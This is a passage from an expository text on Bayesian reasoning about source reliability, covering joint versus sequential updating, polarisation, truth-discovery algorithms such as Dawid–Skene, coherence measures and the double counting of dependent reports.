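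In the earlier example, the agent has a credence of 0.1 in the claim and a trust of 0.6 in the source, and a randomising source would affirm the claim half the time. Suppose the source affirms the claim twice, based on two separate observations. *Joint updating* applies Bayes' rule to both reports together. A reliable source affirms a true claim twice with probability 1, and a randomising source affirms any claim twice with probability 0.25. The four products are 0.06 (true, reliable), 0.01 (true, randomising), 0 (false, reliable) and 0.09 (false, randomising). The agent's new credence is 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44, and its new trust is 0.06/0.16, or about 0.38.

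*Sequential updating* processes one report at a time. After the first affirmation, the agent has a credence of 0.31 and a trust of 0.23. It uses these numbers as its new priors, applies the same formulas, and gets a credence of 0.42 and a trust of 0.16.

| Affirmations so far | Credence, joint | Credence, sequential | Trust, joint | Trust, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
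| 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The credences are close after two reports, but trust has moved in opposite directions. The sequential agent goes wrong because it discards the link between the claim and the source. The first affirmation showed that the source can't be reliable if the claim is false, but an agent that remembers only the two totals treats them as independent, multiplies 0.23 by 0.69, and gives that impossible combination a credence of 0.16. When the source affirms the claim again, the agent penalises the source a second time for the same improbability.

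The same loss makes the order of reports matter. Suppose the source affirms the claim once and denies it once. The joint agent concludes that the source is a randomiser and returns to a credence of 0.1, whichever report came first. The order gives no reason to reach a different conclusion, but the sequential agent ends with a credence of 0.22 and a trust of 0.29 if the affirmation came first, and a credence of 0.15 and a trust of 0.13 if the denial did.

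Merdes and colleagues accept that only the joint calculation is fully rational, but they doubt that real agents could use it, because an agent would have to foresee every future report or remember all the past ones and redo the calculation each time. With one source and one claim, however, the agent can update one report at a time without error if it keeps its credences in all four combinations of a true or false claim and a reliable or unreliable source, instead of just the two totals. This becomes impractical as claims and sources multiply. With 20 of each, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, so any large system needs some shortcut.

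### Does learning trust make beliefs more accurate?

Simulations of Olsson's model normally use the sequential shortcut, so whether it works in practice has to be tested. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) put a single agent in a simulated world where they knew the truth but the agent did not. Merdes and colleagues later extended the test to a sequential version of the Bovens–Hartmann model.

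In each run, an agent heard ten reports from one source about one claim. The experimenters varied the source's true hit rate and the base rate (how often claims of this kind were true) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. The Olsson agent started with a Beta(2,1) distribution (mean two-thirds), and the Bovens–Hartmann agent started with a trust of 0.66. A third agent kept its trust fixed at 0.66, and an optimal agent knew the source's true hit rate. Each agent's score was the squared difference between its final credence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better, and an agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

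When the agents began undecided about the claim, learning how much to trust the source barely helped. The two learning agents scored almost the same as each other and close to the fixed-trust agent, which never learned about its source. With sources that were right more often than not, von Sydow and colleagues report that the Olsson agent did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent.

All three did badly with sources that were usually wrong. A direct calculation for an agent with fixed trust of two-thirds gives an expected score of about 0.015 if the source is right 80% of the time and about 0.91 if it is right 20% of the time. The second score is far worse than the agent would get by ignoring the source.

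An Olsson agent that starts out trusting a source can fail to detect that it always lies, even though the agent's range of possible reliabilities includes sources that are always wrong. Suppose a claim is true and the source repeatedly denies it. The first denial leaves trust at 0.67, because the agent was undecided about the claim, and lowers its credence in the claim to 0.33. The second denial agrees with what the agent now believes, so trust rises to 0.70 and credence falls to 0.2. Each further denial agrees more closely with the agent's beliefs than the one before. The agent can only check whether the reports are consistent, and a source that always lies is as consistent as one that always tells the truth. Starting with a mean trust of 0.5 doesn't help, because the agent then learns nothing about the claim from the source's reports.

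The results change when the agents know the base rate and use it as their prior, as they did in a second set of runs. Suppose 90% of such claims are true and the source keeps denying this one. The first denial lowers the Olsson agent's mean trust in the source from 0.67 to 0.55, and the second lowers it to 0.47. Over those two denials, its credence in the claim falls from 0.9 to 0.79. A third denial raises the credence to 0.81, because the agent has begun to treat the source as a liar.

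This is the right response if the source is a liar, but an honest source would make the same denials when reporting on one of the 10% of claims that are false. In the simulations, the Olsson agent with the base rate as its prior did noticeably better than the other agents when sources were usually wrong, although its errors often remained large. When base rates were extreme and sources were good, it did worse than the fixed-trust agent, and worse than it had without the base rate, because it practically ignored what the sources said.

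Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem, which is how to get an accurate estimate of reliability from the reports themselves and then use it to judge those same reports. Better arithmetic is not enough. Take an agent that updates jointly, starts undecided about the claim and has the same Beta(2,1) trust. If the source affirms the claim *n* times and denies it *m* times, the agent's odds on the claim are

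(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

If 80% of the reports affirm the claim, the odds that it is true approach 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, and stay there even after a million reports. Two explanations fit the reports equally well: the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 20% of the time. The agent favours the first only because its initial trust in the source, a Beta(2,1) distribution, makes 80% reliability four times as probable as 20%. More reports don't weaken the influence of this prior, as they would for an ordinary prior about a claim.

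Merdes and colleagues go further and suggest that the joint agent doesn't really learn about reliability, because its final credence depends only on its initial trust and the reports. That seems too strong. The agent's revised trust in the source has no separate effect on its credence in the present claim, but it does affect how the agent updates when the source reports on another claim.

### How differences in trust drive people apart

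In the Bovens–Hartmann model, two conflicting reports can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if the people start with different levels of trust in the sources, although a single report can't.

Suppose two readers are undecided about a claim that a newspaper affirms and a blog denies. One trusts the newspaper at 0.6 and the blog at 0.2, and the other trusts the blog at 0.6 and the newspaper at 0.2. With *a* at 0.5, a source trusted at 0.6 shifts the odds by a factor of 4, and a source trusted at 0.2 shifts them by a factor of 1.5. The reader who trusts the newspaper more therefore moves to odds of 4/1.5, a credence of 0.73, and the other reader moves to 0.27. Confirmation bias did not cause this disagreement, because both readers began undecided.

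Both readers' trust in the sources also changes. The newspaper's reader now trusts the newspaper at 0.55 and the blog at 0.09, and the blog's reader again has the reverse. Each trusts their favourite source slightly less than before and has almost stopped trusting the other.

Polarisation is not inevitable. If the newspaper's reader had started at 0.27 and the blog's reader at 0.73, the same two reports would have brought both to 0.5. If each reader trusts the two sources equally, the reports cancel out. For two people who start with different credences and whose trust values are drawn at random, the chance that they move further apart in opposite directions is one in four.

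The 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues used networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents who received occasional evidence about one claim and passed on their opinions when they were confident enough. The researchers counted a group as polarised if at least one member's credence was above 0.999 and another's was below 0.001. Learning trust made little difference to average accuracy, as in the single-agent simulations, but it did produce polarisation. Even without communication, some groups that learned trust polarised, while groups with fixed trust never did. Communication increased polarisation for both kinds of agent, and more so in larger networks.

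The split among isolated trust-learners is largely due to the sequential shortcut. By the formula above, an isolated agent that updated jointly from the same starting point would need about a thousand unanimous reports to pass 0.999, and these simulations lasted only 50 steps. A sequential learner reaches that level much sooner because each report that agrees with its current opinion also raises the weight it gives the next one. Joint updating would not remove the effect of communication, however, because agents in these networks also wrongly treat their neighbours' opinions as independent evidence.

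Learning how much to trust sources can still help when time is short. Von Sydow and colleagues studied networks of 50 agents in which the claim was true and evidence from the world was right 66% of the time. Agents that communicated and learned trust in this way approached the truth fastest, but communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the trust-learners had settled on the wrong answer and had come to treat contrary reports as lies. The researchers disagreed with one another about how to interpret this. If the claim is that there is a tiger in the forest, a quick decision may be worth leaving some agents permanently wrong.

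### Comparing many sources on many claims

These difficulties arise when an agent judges one claim at a time. If several sources report on many claims, the agent can estimate how reliable each source is from their patterns of agreement, even if nobody finds out which claims are true.

Suppose each source has a fixed hit rate R, the same for true and false claims, and that the sources' errors are independent. Let *d* = 2R − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin-tosser and −1 for a perfect liar. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

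2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = *d*₁*d*₂

Write *c*₁₂ for the left-hand side. Three sources give three such equations in three unknowns, and the solution for the first source is

*d*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃

If sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then *d*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. So *d*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and source 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agent learns this without checking any claims, but it can't tell whether all three sources tend to be right or all three tend to be wrong. It must again assume that its sources are mostly honest, though one assumption now covers the whole group.

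In practice, records are short and the equations hold only approximately, so researchers use algorithms that alternate between estimating which claims are true and estimating how reliable each source is. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the standard method to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. The table shows the first two rounds of a simplified version with five sources, six claims and one hit rate per source.

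| Source | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Claim 6 | Hit rate, round 1 | Hit rate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| C | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| D | no | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.50 | 0.40 |

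1. The algorithm starts with the vote shares. Three of the five sources say yes to claim 6, so its credence in that claim is 0.6.
2. It estimates each source's hit rate as its average credence in the answers that source gave. A's answers have credences of 0.8 on the first four claims, 0.6 on claim 5 and 0.4 on claim 6, an average of 0.70.
3. It recalculates each claim with Bayes' rule, using those hit rates and even prior odds. On claim 6, A and B together contribute (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 in favour of no, C contributes 2.75 in favour of yes, and D and E contribute nothing. The credence in yes falls from 0.6 to 0.34.
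4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. After the second round, the credence in yes is 0.03.

The algorithm rejects the majority answer on claim 6 because two of the three sources that said yes often disagreed with the others on other claims. The full Dawid–Skene method also estimates how common each answer is and gives each source a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a source that says yes too often.

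TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, alternates in the same way but scores claims differently. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) explains, a source's trust T is the average confidence of the claims it makes, and each source that supports a claim adds −ln(1 − T) to the claim's score. Similar claims also raise each other's scores, a damping factor allows for sources that aren't independent, and a final formula turns the score into a confidence. A source with a trust of 0.99 adds 4.6 and one with a trust of 0.5 adds 0.69, so seven mediocre sources outweigh one excellent one. That can be reasonable for a question with many possible answers, such as who wrote a book, because a source that is right half the time is far better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, such a source is no better than chance, so seven of them shouldn't outweigh the excellent one.

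Researchers now run these algorithms on the output of language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model answers the same questions using each source's documents separately. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, takes a weighted vote on each question, and scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, ignoring questions the source didn't answer. It then converts the score *w* into a voting weight of N*w* − 1, where N is the number of sources. With four sources, a source that agrees with the winning answer a quarter of the time gets a weight of zero.

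### What the comparison has to assume

These methods make assumptions that the reports alone can't fully test. One is that a source is equally reliable on every claim. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD that relaxes this assumption. GLAD gives each source an ability α and each question an ease β, and the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A source with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 62% when β = 0.25.

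Most of the algorithms start by giving every source the same weight, which favours the majority. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) cites a task in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. To show what truth discovery can do, the survey gives an example in which three sources report the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the sources say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but truth discovery picks Hawaii.

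Agreement alone can't produce that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, all three sources differ on Gandhi, and source 1 agrees with source 2 on Washington and with source 3 on Obama. Sources 2 and 3 therefore agree with the other sources equally often, so a method that accepts the majority answer on Washington must also accept it on Obama, unless a lucky guess about Gandhi breaks the tie. The agent needs outside knowledge to prefer source 2.

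Two sources give only one rate of agreement, which isn't enough to work out both hit rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to two language-model classifiers. To make this work, the researchers set the starting values from 400 human labels and built in the assumption that each classifier tends to be right.

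The most fragile assumption is that errors are independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists it, along with constant behaviour, among the basic conditions of the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose source 1 is right 90% of the time, source 2 is right 60% of the time, and source 3 copies source 2. Sources 2 and 3 always agree, so the three-source formula gives them a hit rate of 100% and source 1 a hit rate of 58%. Some algorithms try to detect copying and correct for it, but the others count agreement between copies as evidence of accuracy.

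A colluding majority can exploit this. Suppose C, D and E agree to give the same false answer to all six claims, while A and B always tell the truth. The algorithm starts with a credence of 0.6 in each lie, so it estimates hit rates of 0.6 for the liars and 0.4 for the honest sources. Using those rates, it raises its credence in each lie to 0.88. After further rounds, it is almost certain that A and B are the liars.

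Knowing a few outcomes can undo this. If the agent knows the truth about just one of the six claims and holds it fixed, the estimated hit rates are equal after one round, and the honest sources have higher estimates from the next round on. Li and colleagues also report in their survey that even a small set of known truths can improve results.

But colluders can also tell the truth about the first five claims and lie together only about the sixth. The algorithm then gives them an estimated hit rate of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the honest sources, and its credence in the lie reaches 0.97 after one round. Checking the other five claims would not expose the colluders, because they told the truth about all of them.

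## When does agreement among independent sources support a claim?

The colluders in the last example made a lie look well supported by agreeing on it beforehand. When sources have had no chance to confer, their agreement is much harder to explain unless they are telling the truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946 about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). One such witness may do little to make an improbable story credible. But a false witness could have told many different stories, so two false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one.

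### Lewis's argument in numbers

Suppose that one of *k* equally likely suspects committed a crime, and two sources each name a suspect. A reliable source names the culprit, and a randomising source names each of the *k* suspects with equal probability. The agent assigns each source a 0.5 probability of being reliable. This is the Bovens–Hartmann model with *a* equal to the prior, 1/*k*.

With ten suspects, a source names the culprit with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and any particular innocent person with probability 0.05. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 11. The prior odds that a given suspect is guilty are 1 to 9. One report naming that suspect raises the odds to 11 to 9, a credence of 0.55, and a second raises them to 121 to 9, a credence of 0.93. With two suspects, the likelihood ratio is only 3, but the prior odds are even.

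| Number of suspects | Credence after one report | Credence after two that agree | Trust in each source after they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.98 |

At this level of trust, each report multiplies the odds by *k* + 1, and the prior odds are 1/(*k* − 1). A longer list of suspects makes each report stronger evidence but lowers the prior probability that any given suspect is guilty. After one report, these two effects largely cancel. The prior counts only once, so the second report raises the odds by the full factor of *k* + 1. Agreement on a specific, improbable detail is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question.

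Agreement also raises trust in the sources. A single report leaves the probability that its source is reliable at 0.5, for the same reason that printing the winning lottery number didn't change readers' trust in the newspaper. When two sources pick the same person out of ten, the probability that each is reliable rises to 0.85.

Lewis's witnesses can be much less reliable than these. If there are 1,000 possible stories and the agent's trust in each witness is only 0.1, one report raises the agent's credence in a story to 0.10, and a second witness telling the same story raises it to 0.93.

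The calculation assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, which they often aren't. Two careless writers may both name Sydney as the capital of Australia without having read each other. Suppose one of ten suspects is so notorious that a randomising source names him half the time. Each report against him then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. One report gives a credence of 0.25 and two give 0.50, compared with 0.93 for two reports when the guesses were spread evenly. The sources are still conditionally independent, so an agent that checks only for copying would miss the problem.

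### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis thought that each witness needed some credibility to begin with. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) calls this his negative thesis. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if their reports had no credibility at the start.

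In the standard probability model, Lewis was right. A report that doesn't change the agent's credence by itself is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If several such reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, so their combined ratio is also 1. Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson generalised it in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002).

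William Roche suggests a more charitable reading of BonJour, in which a report lacks credibility if it leaves the agent's credence at 0.5. On that reading, agreement can support a claim even when each report alone lacks credibility, as BonJour said. With 100 suspects, one report brings the credence to almost exactly 0.5, and a second that agrees brings it to 0.99. But the first report has already raised the credence from 0.01, so it was evidence on its own.

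Huemer later changed his mind in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He now prefers to test whether a report has credibility of its own by asking whether it would still raise the agent's credence if the agent learned that the other witness had not backed it up. Agreement can still strengthen a report that fails this test. But he concedes more to Lewis here than it may seem. Suppose an unsupported report leaves the agent's credence unchanged and a supported one raises it. Then a report that the agent has not yet compared with the other witness's must raise it somewhat, because the credence at that point is an average of the credences in the two cases, so the report already has some credibility by the ordinary standard.

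### When the sources report different claims

Independent sources often report different things that fit together. In one of Olsson's examples, a dubious witness puts John at the scene of a robbery, another says that John has a gun, and a third says that he deposited a large sum in his bank account shortly after the robbery. Together, their reports make a strong case against John.

In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann give a formula for the credence that all the claims in such a set are true. They assume that all sources are equally reliable and that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. As before, *p* is the probability that a source affirms a claim if it is true, and *q* is the probability that it affirms the claim if it is false. Let *x* = *q*/*p*. Then *x* is 0.25 for a source that is right 80% of the time and 1 for a source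 that randomises.

If exactly *i* of the *n* claims are false, the probability that the sources affirm all of them is *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ*q*ⁱ, which is *p*ⁿ times *x*ⁱ. Let *a*ᵢ be the prior probability that exactly *i* claims are false. Bayes' rule then gives

P(all *n* claims true | all *n* reports) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

The common factor *p*ⁿ cancels. Each additional false claim multiplies the weight of a rival possibility by *x*, so when the sources are good, the possibilities in which several of them are wrong quickly become unlikely.

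The formula helps settle a dispute about adding information. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence can't be a guide to truth, because adding a claim to a set may make the set more coherent but can never make it more probable that all its claims are true. For example, Jane's report that Tweety is a bird and Carl's report that Tweety can't fly fit together poorly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin.

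Klein and Warfield overlook the fact that Rick's report is also evidence. Suppose that half the animals in a collection are birds and half can't fly, but only 1% are flightless birds, all of them penguins. With *x* = 0.1, the credence that Jane and Carl are both right is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.098 + 0.0001), or about 0.09. After Rick's report, the credence that all three are right is 0.50. If Jane and Carl are both right about Tweety, Rick must be right too, because every flightless bird in the collection is a penguin. Luc Bovens and Olsson made the general point in 2002 with an example of their own.

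### Measuring coherence

Philosophers have tried to assign a single number to how well claims fit together. The *overlap measure*, which David Glass and Olsson proposed independently, is the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which is what that probability would be if the claims were statistically independent.

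The overlap between two witnesses' statements is 1 whether both say "Steve did it" or both say "Steve, Martin or David did it". When witnesses say the same thing, Shogenji's measure equals 1 divided by the probability of what they said, so it is higher when both name only Steve, which is the less probable claim. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking the agreement is.

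Bovens and Hartmann start instead from the effect of coherence on belief. They calculate the credence that all the claims are true, then divide it by what the credence would have been if the claims had been equivalent and had the same joint prior *a*₀. Their example is a corpse that is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares on a map of Tokyo. Two sources each report a range of squares:

| Ranges reported | Overlap | Shogenji | Bovens–Hartmann ratio, *x* = 0.1 | Bovens–Hartmann ratio, *x* = 0.5 |
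|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly shared: 41–60 and 51–70 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Nearly identical: 50–60 and 51–61 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Broad: 26–60 and 41–75 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The nearly identical ranges score highest on every measure. The broad ranges score higher than the partly shared ones on overlap but lower on Shogenji's measure. On the Bovens–Hartmann ratio, which of these two pairs scores higher depends on how reliable the sources are. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that there is no fact about which of the two is more coherent, since the broad ranges share a larger proportion of their squares but narrow down the corpse's location less.

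More seriously, adding a claim can never raise the overlap measure, so it gives the wrong answer in the penguin example. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, object that it can also give a high score to claims that make each other less likely. In their example, Mr A and Ms B are both likely to attend a party, but B is less likely to go if A does. The overlap between "A went" and "B went" is 0.55. In a second case, both rarely go to parties, but B is much more likely to go when A does. The overlap is then only 0.26, although the two reports fit together better. Hartmann and Trpin therefore divide the overlap by the value it would have if the claims were unrelated.

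### Why no ranking always tracks the truth

One might still hope that a better measure would always give the higher score to the set that deserves more belief. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four assumptions behind this hope contradict one another:

- *Separability*: the more coherent a set of claims is, the more confident the agent should be that they are all true, other things being equal.
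- *Holism*: coherence applies to sets of any size, and not only to how well a single claim fits the agent's background beliefs.
- *Ordering*: any two sets can be ranked, or tie.
- *Probabilism*: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

Take two sets of three claims. Set A has (*a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) = (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), and set B has (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Both have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so neither starts with an advantage. The credence that all three claims are true, once the sources have affirmed them, is:

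| False-positive rate divided by true-positive rate (*x*) | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (good sources) | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.8 (poor sources) | 0.282 | 0.278 |

When the sources are good, almost the only serious alternative to all three claims being true is that exactly one is false. Set A gives that alternative more weight than set B does, so the reports support set A less. Reports from poor sources rule out much less, but they count most strongly against all three claims being false. Set A gives that possibility twice the weight that set B does, so here the reports support set A more. A measure that ranks set A higher is wrong when the sources are good, and one that ranks set B higher is wrong when they are poor. No measure can be right in both cases if it depends only on the claims, because its ranking stays the same when the sources change.

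If the joint prior is fixed, the reversal requires at least three claims. With two claims, the set with the lower *a*₁ deserves more belief at every *x* between 0 and 1. The differences in this example are also small. The result rules out a perfect ranking, but it doesn't show that coherence is a poor guide in most cases.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a separate result for the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses say exactly the same thing. He uses the model of the suspects, where the reliability of the witnesses is uncertain. If *h* is the prior and *r* is the agent's trust in each witness, the credence after they agree is

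(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

As *h* rises from 0 to 1, this credence falls until *h* = *r*/(1 + *r*) and then rises. For a trust of 0.5, the lowest point is at one in three, which is why the table of suspects has its lowest value there. For a trust of 0.05, it is at about one in 21. With a trust of 0.5, agreement on one of ten suspects gives a credence of 0.93, and agreement on one of two gives 0.90. With a trust of 0.05, the figures are 0.21 and 0.55. A measure that ranks either agreement as more coherent will therefore be wrong at one of these levels of trust. Olsson extends the argument to all values of *h* and concludes that only a measure that gives every such agreement the same score avoids the problem, and that measure cannot distinguish them.

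Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, Olsson lets the prior vary, because he thinks it can't be separated from coherence. At a trust of 0.05, the two reports multiply the odds by 2.3 when there are ten suspects and by only 1.2 when there are two, so agreement on the more specific claim is still the stronger evidence. It leaves the agent with a lower credence only because the prior was 0.1 instead of 0.5. An agent that uses Bayes' rule accounts for the prior and the evidence separately, so the theorem is a problem mainly for somebody who wants to infer a final credence from the coherence of the reports alone.

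### How defenders of coherence reply

Bovens and Hartmann would give up Ordering. They rank two sets only if one has the higher ratio at every level of reliability, so the nearly identical ranges in Tokyo rank above the partly shared ones, while the broad ranges remain unranked against the partly shared ones. Olsson objects that a measure could give troublesome sets equal scores. But ties are transitive, so they can spread to sets that ought to differ, as happens in his own theorem. The partial ranking also has a problem, which Bovens and Hartmann acknowledge in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity* (2005). Their criterion systematically gives a certain kind of counterintuitive result by leaving sets unranked.

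Other defenders, including Meijs and Douven (2007), dispute what the theorems hold equal. Shogenji had earlier proposed comparing only sets of claims whose individual probabilities have the same product. The set with the higher joint prior then always scores higher on his coherence measure, but this is almost true by definition, since the measure is the joint prior divided by that product.

Greater coherence also does not guarantee a higher probability of truth once the agent takes the reports into account. Suppose two unrelated claims each have a probability of 0.3. In a second pair, the claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the less probable claim implies the other. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.09 for each pair. Shogenji's measure is 1 for the unrelated claims and 1.11 for the second pair, but with *x* = 0.5 the credence that both claims are true is 0.21 for the unrelated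 claims and 0.19 for the second pair. Adding enough conditions would remove the counterexamples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this risks making coherence a guide to truth by definition.

Coherence may be better evidence about the sources than about the claims. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, ask whether greater coherence makes it more probable that the witnesses are reliable. It does in the table of suspects, where credence in guilt dips at three suspects but trust in the sources rises steadily with the length of the list, whatever trust the agent starts with. When witnesses agree completely, Shogenji's measure equals the number of suspects, so it ranks these cases correctly. Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure ranks cases correctly in every situation.

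Coherence may also be a good, though fallible, rule of thumb. Angere's *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) compares measures of coherence by how well they help an agent with only partial knowledge assign probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the more coherent set in his simulations was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures.

Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence could distinguish entirely true sets of two to seven claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random possible worlds, picked one as the actual world and calculated the coherence of random sets of claims. All four overlap-based measures they tried did better than chance. On larger sets, their new measure and a much more laborious one did best. But the simulations required every claim to have some support from a true piece of evidence. They added this condition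 because a fairy tale can be highly coherent without any connection to reality. The condition is close to Lewis's requirement that each report have some credibility of its own.

### What a consistent set of documents shows

Documents are consistent if they can all be true, but consistent documents don't necessarily support one another. Suppose an AI system retrieves three independent pages, each right 80% of the time, and each claim they make has a prior of 0.5. If all three pages affirm the same claim, its odds rise to 64 to 1, a credence of 0.98. If they affirm three unrelated claims, the pages are still consistent, but each claim has a credence of only 0.8 because a single page supports it, and the credence that all three claims are true is 0.51.

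Agreement between documents is weak evidence if they copied one another, or if careless writers would all have made the same mistake. Agreement on an exact date or an unusual measurement is therefore usually stronger evidence than agreement on a general conclusion, provided the writers found that detail independently and no common error would have produced it.

Contradiction is easier to interpret, since at least one of two contradictory documents must be wrong. But a set can contain a serious conflict that checking each document against the rest would miss. Lewis called a set of claims congruent if each is more probable assuming the rest are true. Olsson describes a town in which all and only the students like parties, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. Four reports say, respectively, that a murder suspect is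 a student, likes parties, is in their eighties and watches birds. Each report is more probable given the other three, so the set passes Lewis's test, although almost nobody in town fits the whole description. The same thing can happen when a search for a name returns pages about two different people.

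## How much should copied or partly dependent reports count?

Three news sites that print the same press release give an agent three reports but only one piece of evidence. If the agent multiplies three likelihood ratios anyway, it is *double counting*. This error comes from ignoring *source dependence*, meaning any link between reports that makes them tend to be right or wrong together. Copying is the extreme case. If two sites instead read the same data set and each made its own mistakes, the second report still adds some evidence.

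### Three networks for two reports

Let A and B be two reports that affirm a claim H, and let E be evidence such as a laboratory result. In all three networks below, each report is right 74% of the time, so one affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 2.85. In the shared-origin network, the laboratory is right 80% of the time, and each report relays the laboratory's result correctly 90% of the time.

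| Network | Arrows | Likelihood ratio of both reports | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | H → A, H → B | 8.10 | 0.89 |
| Shared origin | H → E, E → A, E → B | 3.82 | 0.79 |
| Copying | H → A → B | 2.85 | 0.74 |

If B copies A verbatim, B adds no evidence, because it repeats A's claim whether the claim is true or false. If A and B both report the same laboratory's result, B helps rule out a misreport by A. But B can't correct the laboratory's own errors, so the ratio never exceeds 4, however many pages relay the result.

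*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves the general version of this limit, which is that reports derived only from one body of evidence can't together contain more information about a claim than that evidence does. The paper calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already in hand. The name comes from Sybil attacks on computer networks, in which one participant poses as many. A language model that paraphrases a document may be a partial exception, because it can correct the text using what it learned in training.

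### What a group of related reports is worth

For numerical estimates, such as forecasts of a company's revenue, a short formula gives the value of a group. If *k* estimates have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this rule to the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for every estimate and the same correlation for every pair.

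If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, three estimates count as 3/1.6 = 1.875 independent ones. 30% of each estimate's error variance can be treated as shared by the group and 70% as its own. Averaging three estimates cuts the unshared part to a third and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 0.533, and 1/0.533 is 1.875. Ten estimates count as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

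Reports that simply affirm or deny a claim don't have normal errors, so the rule is only an approximation for them. Shao and colleagues work out the exact values for a model in which a source holds a hidden yes-or-no answer and issues several noisy reports of it. Each report is right 65% of the time. When three reports from one source agree, the results are:

| Correlation between reports being right | Worth by the Clemen–Winkler rule | Exact worth | Exact credence, starting from 0.5 |
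|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

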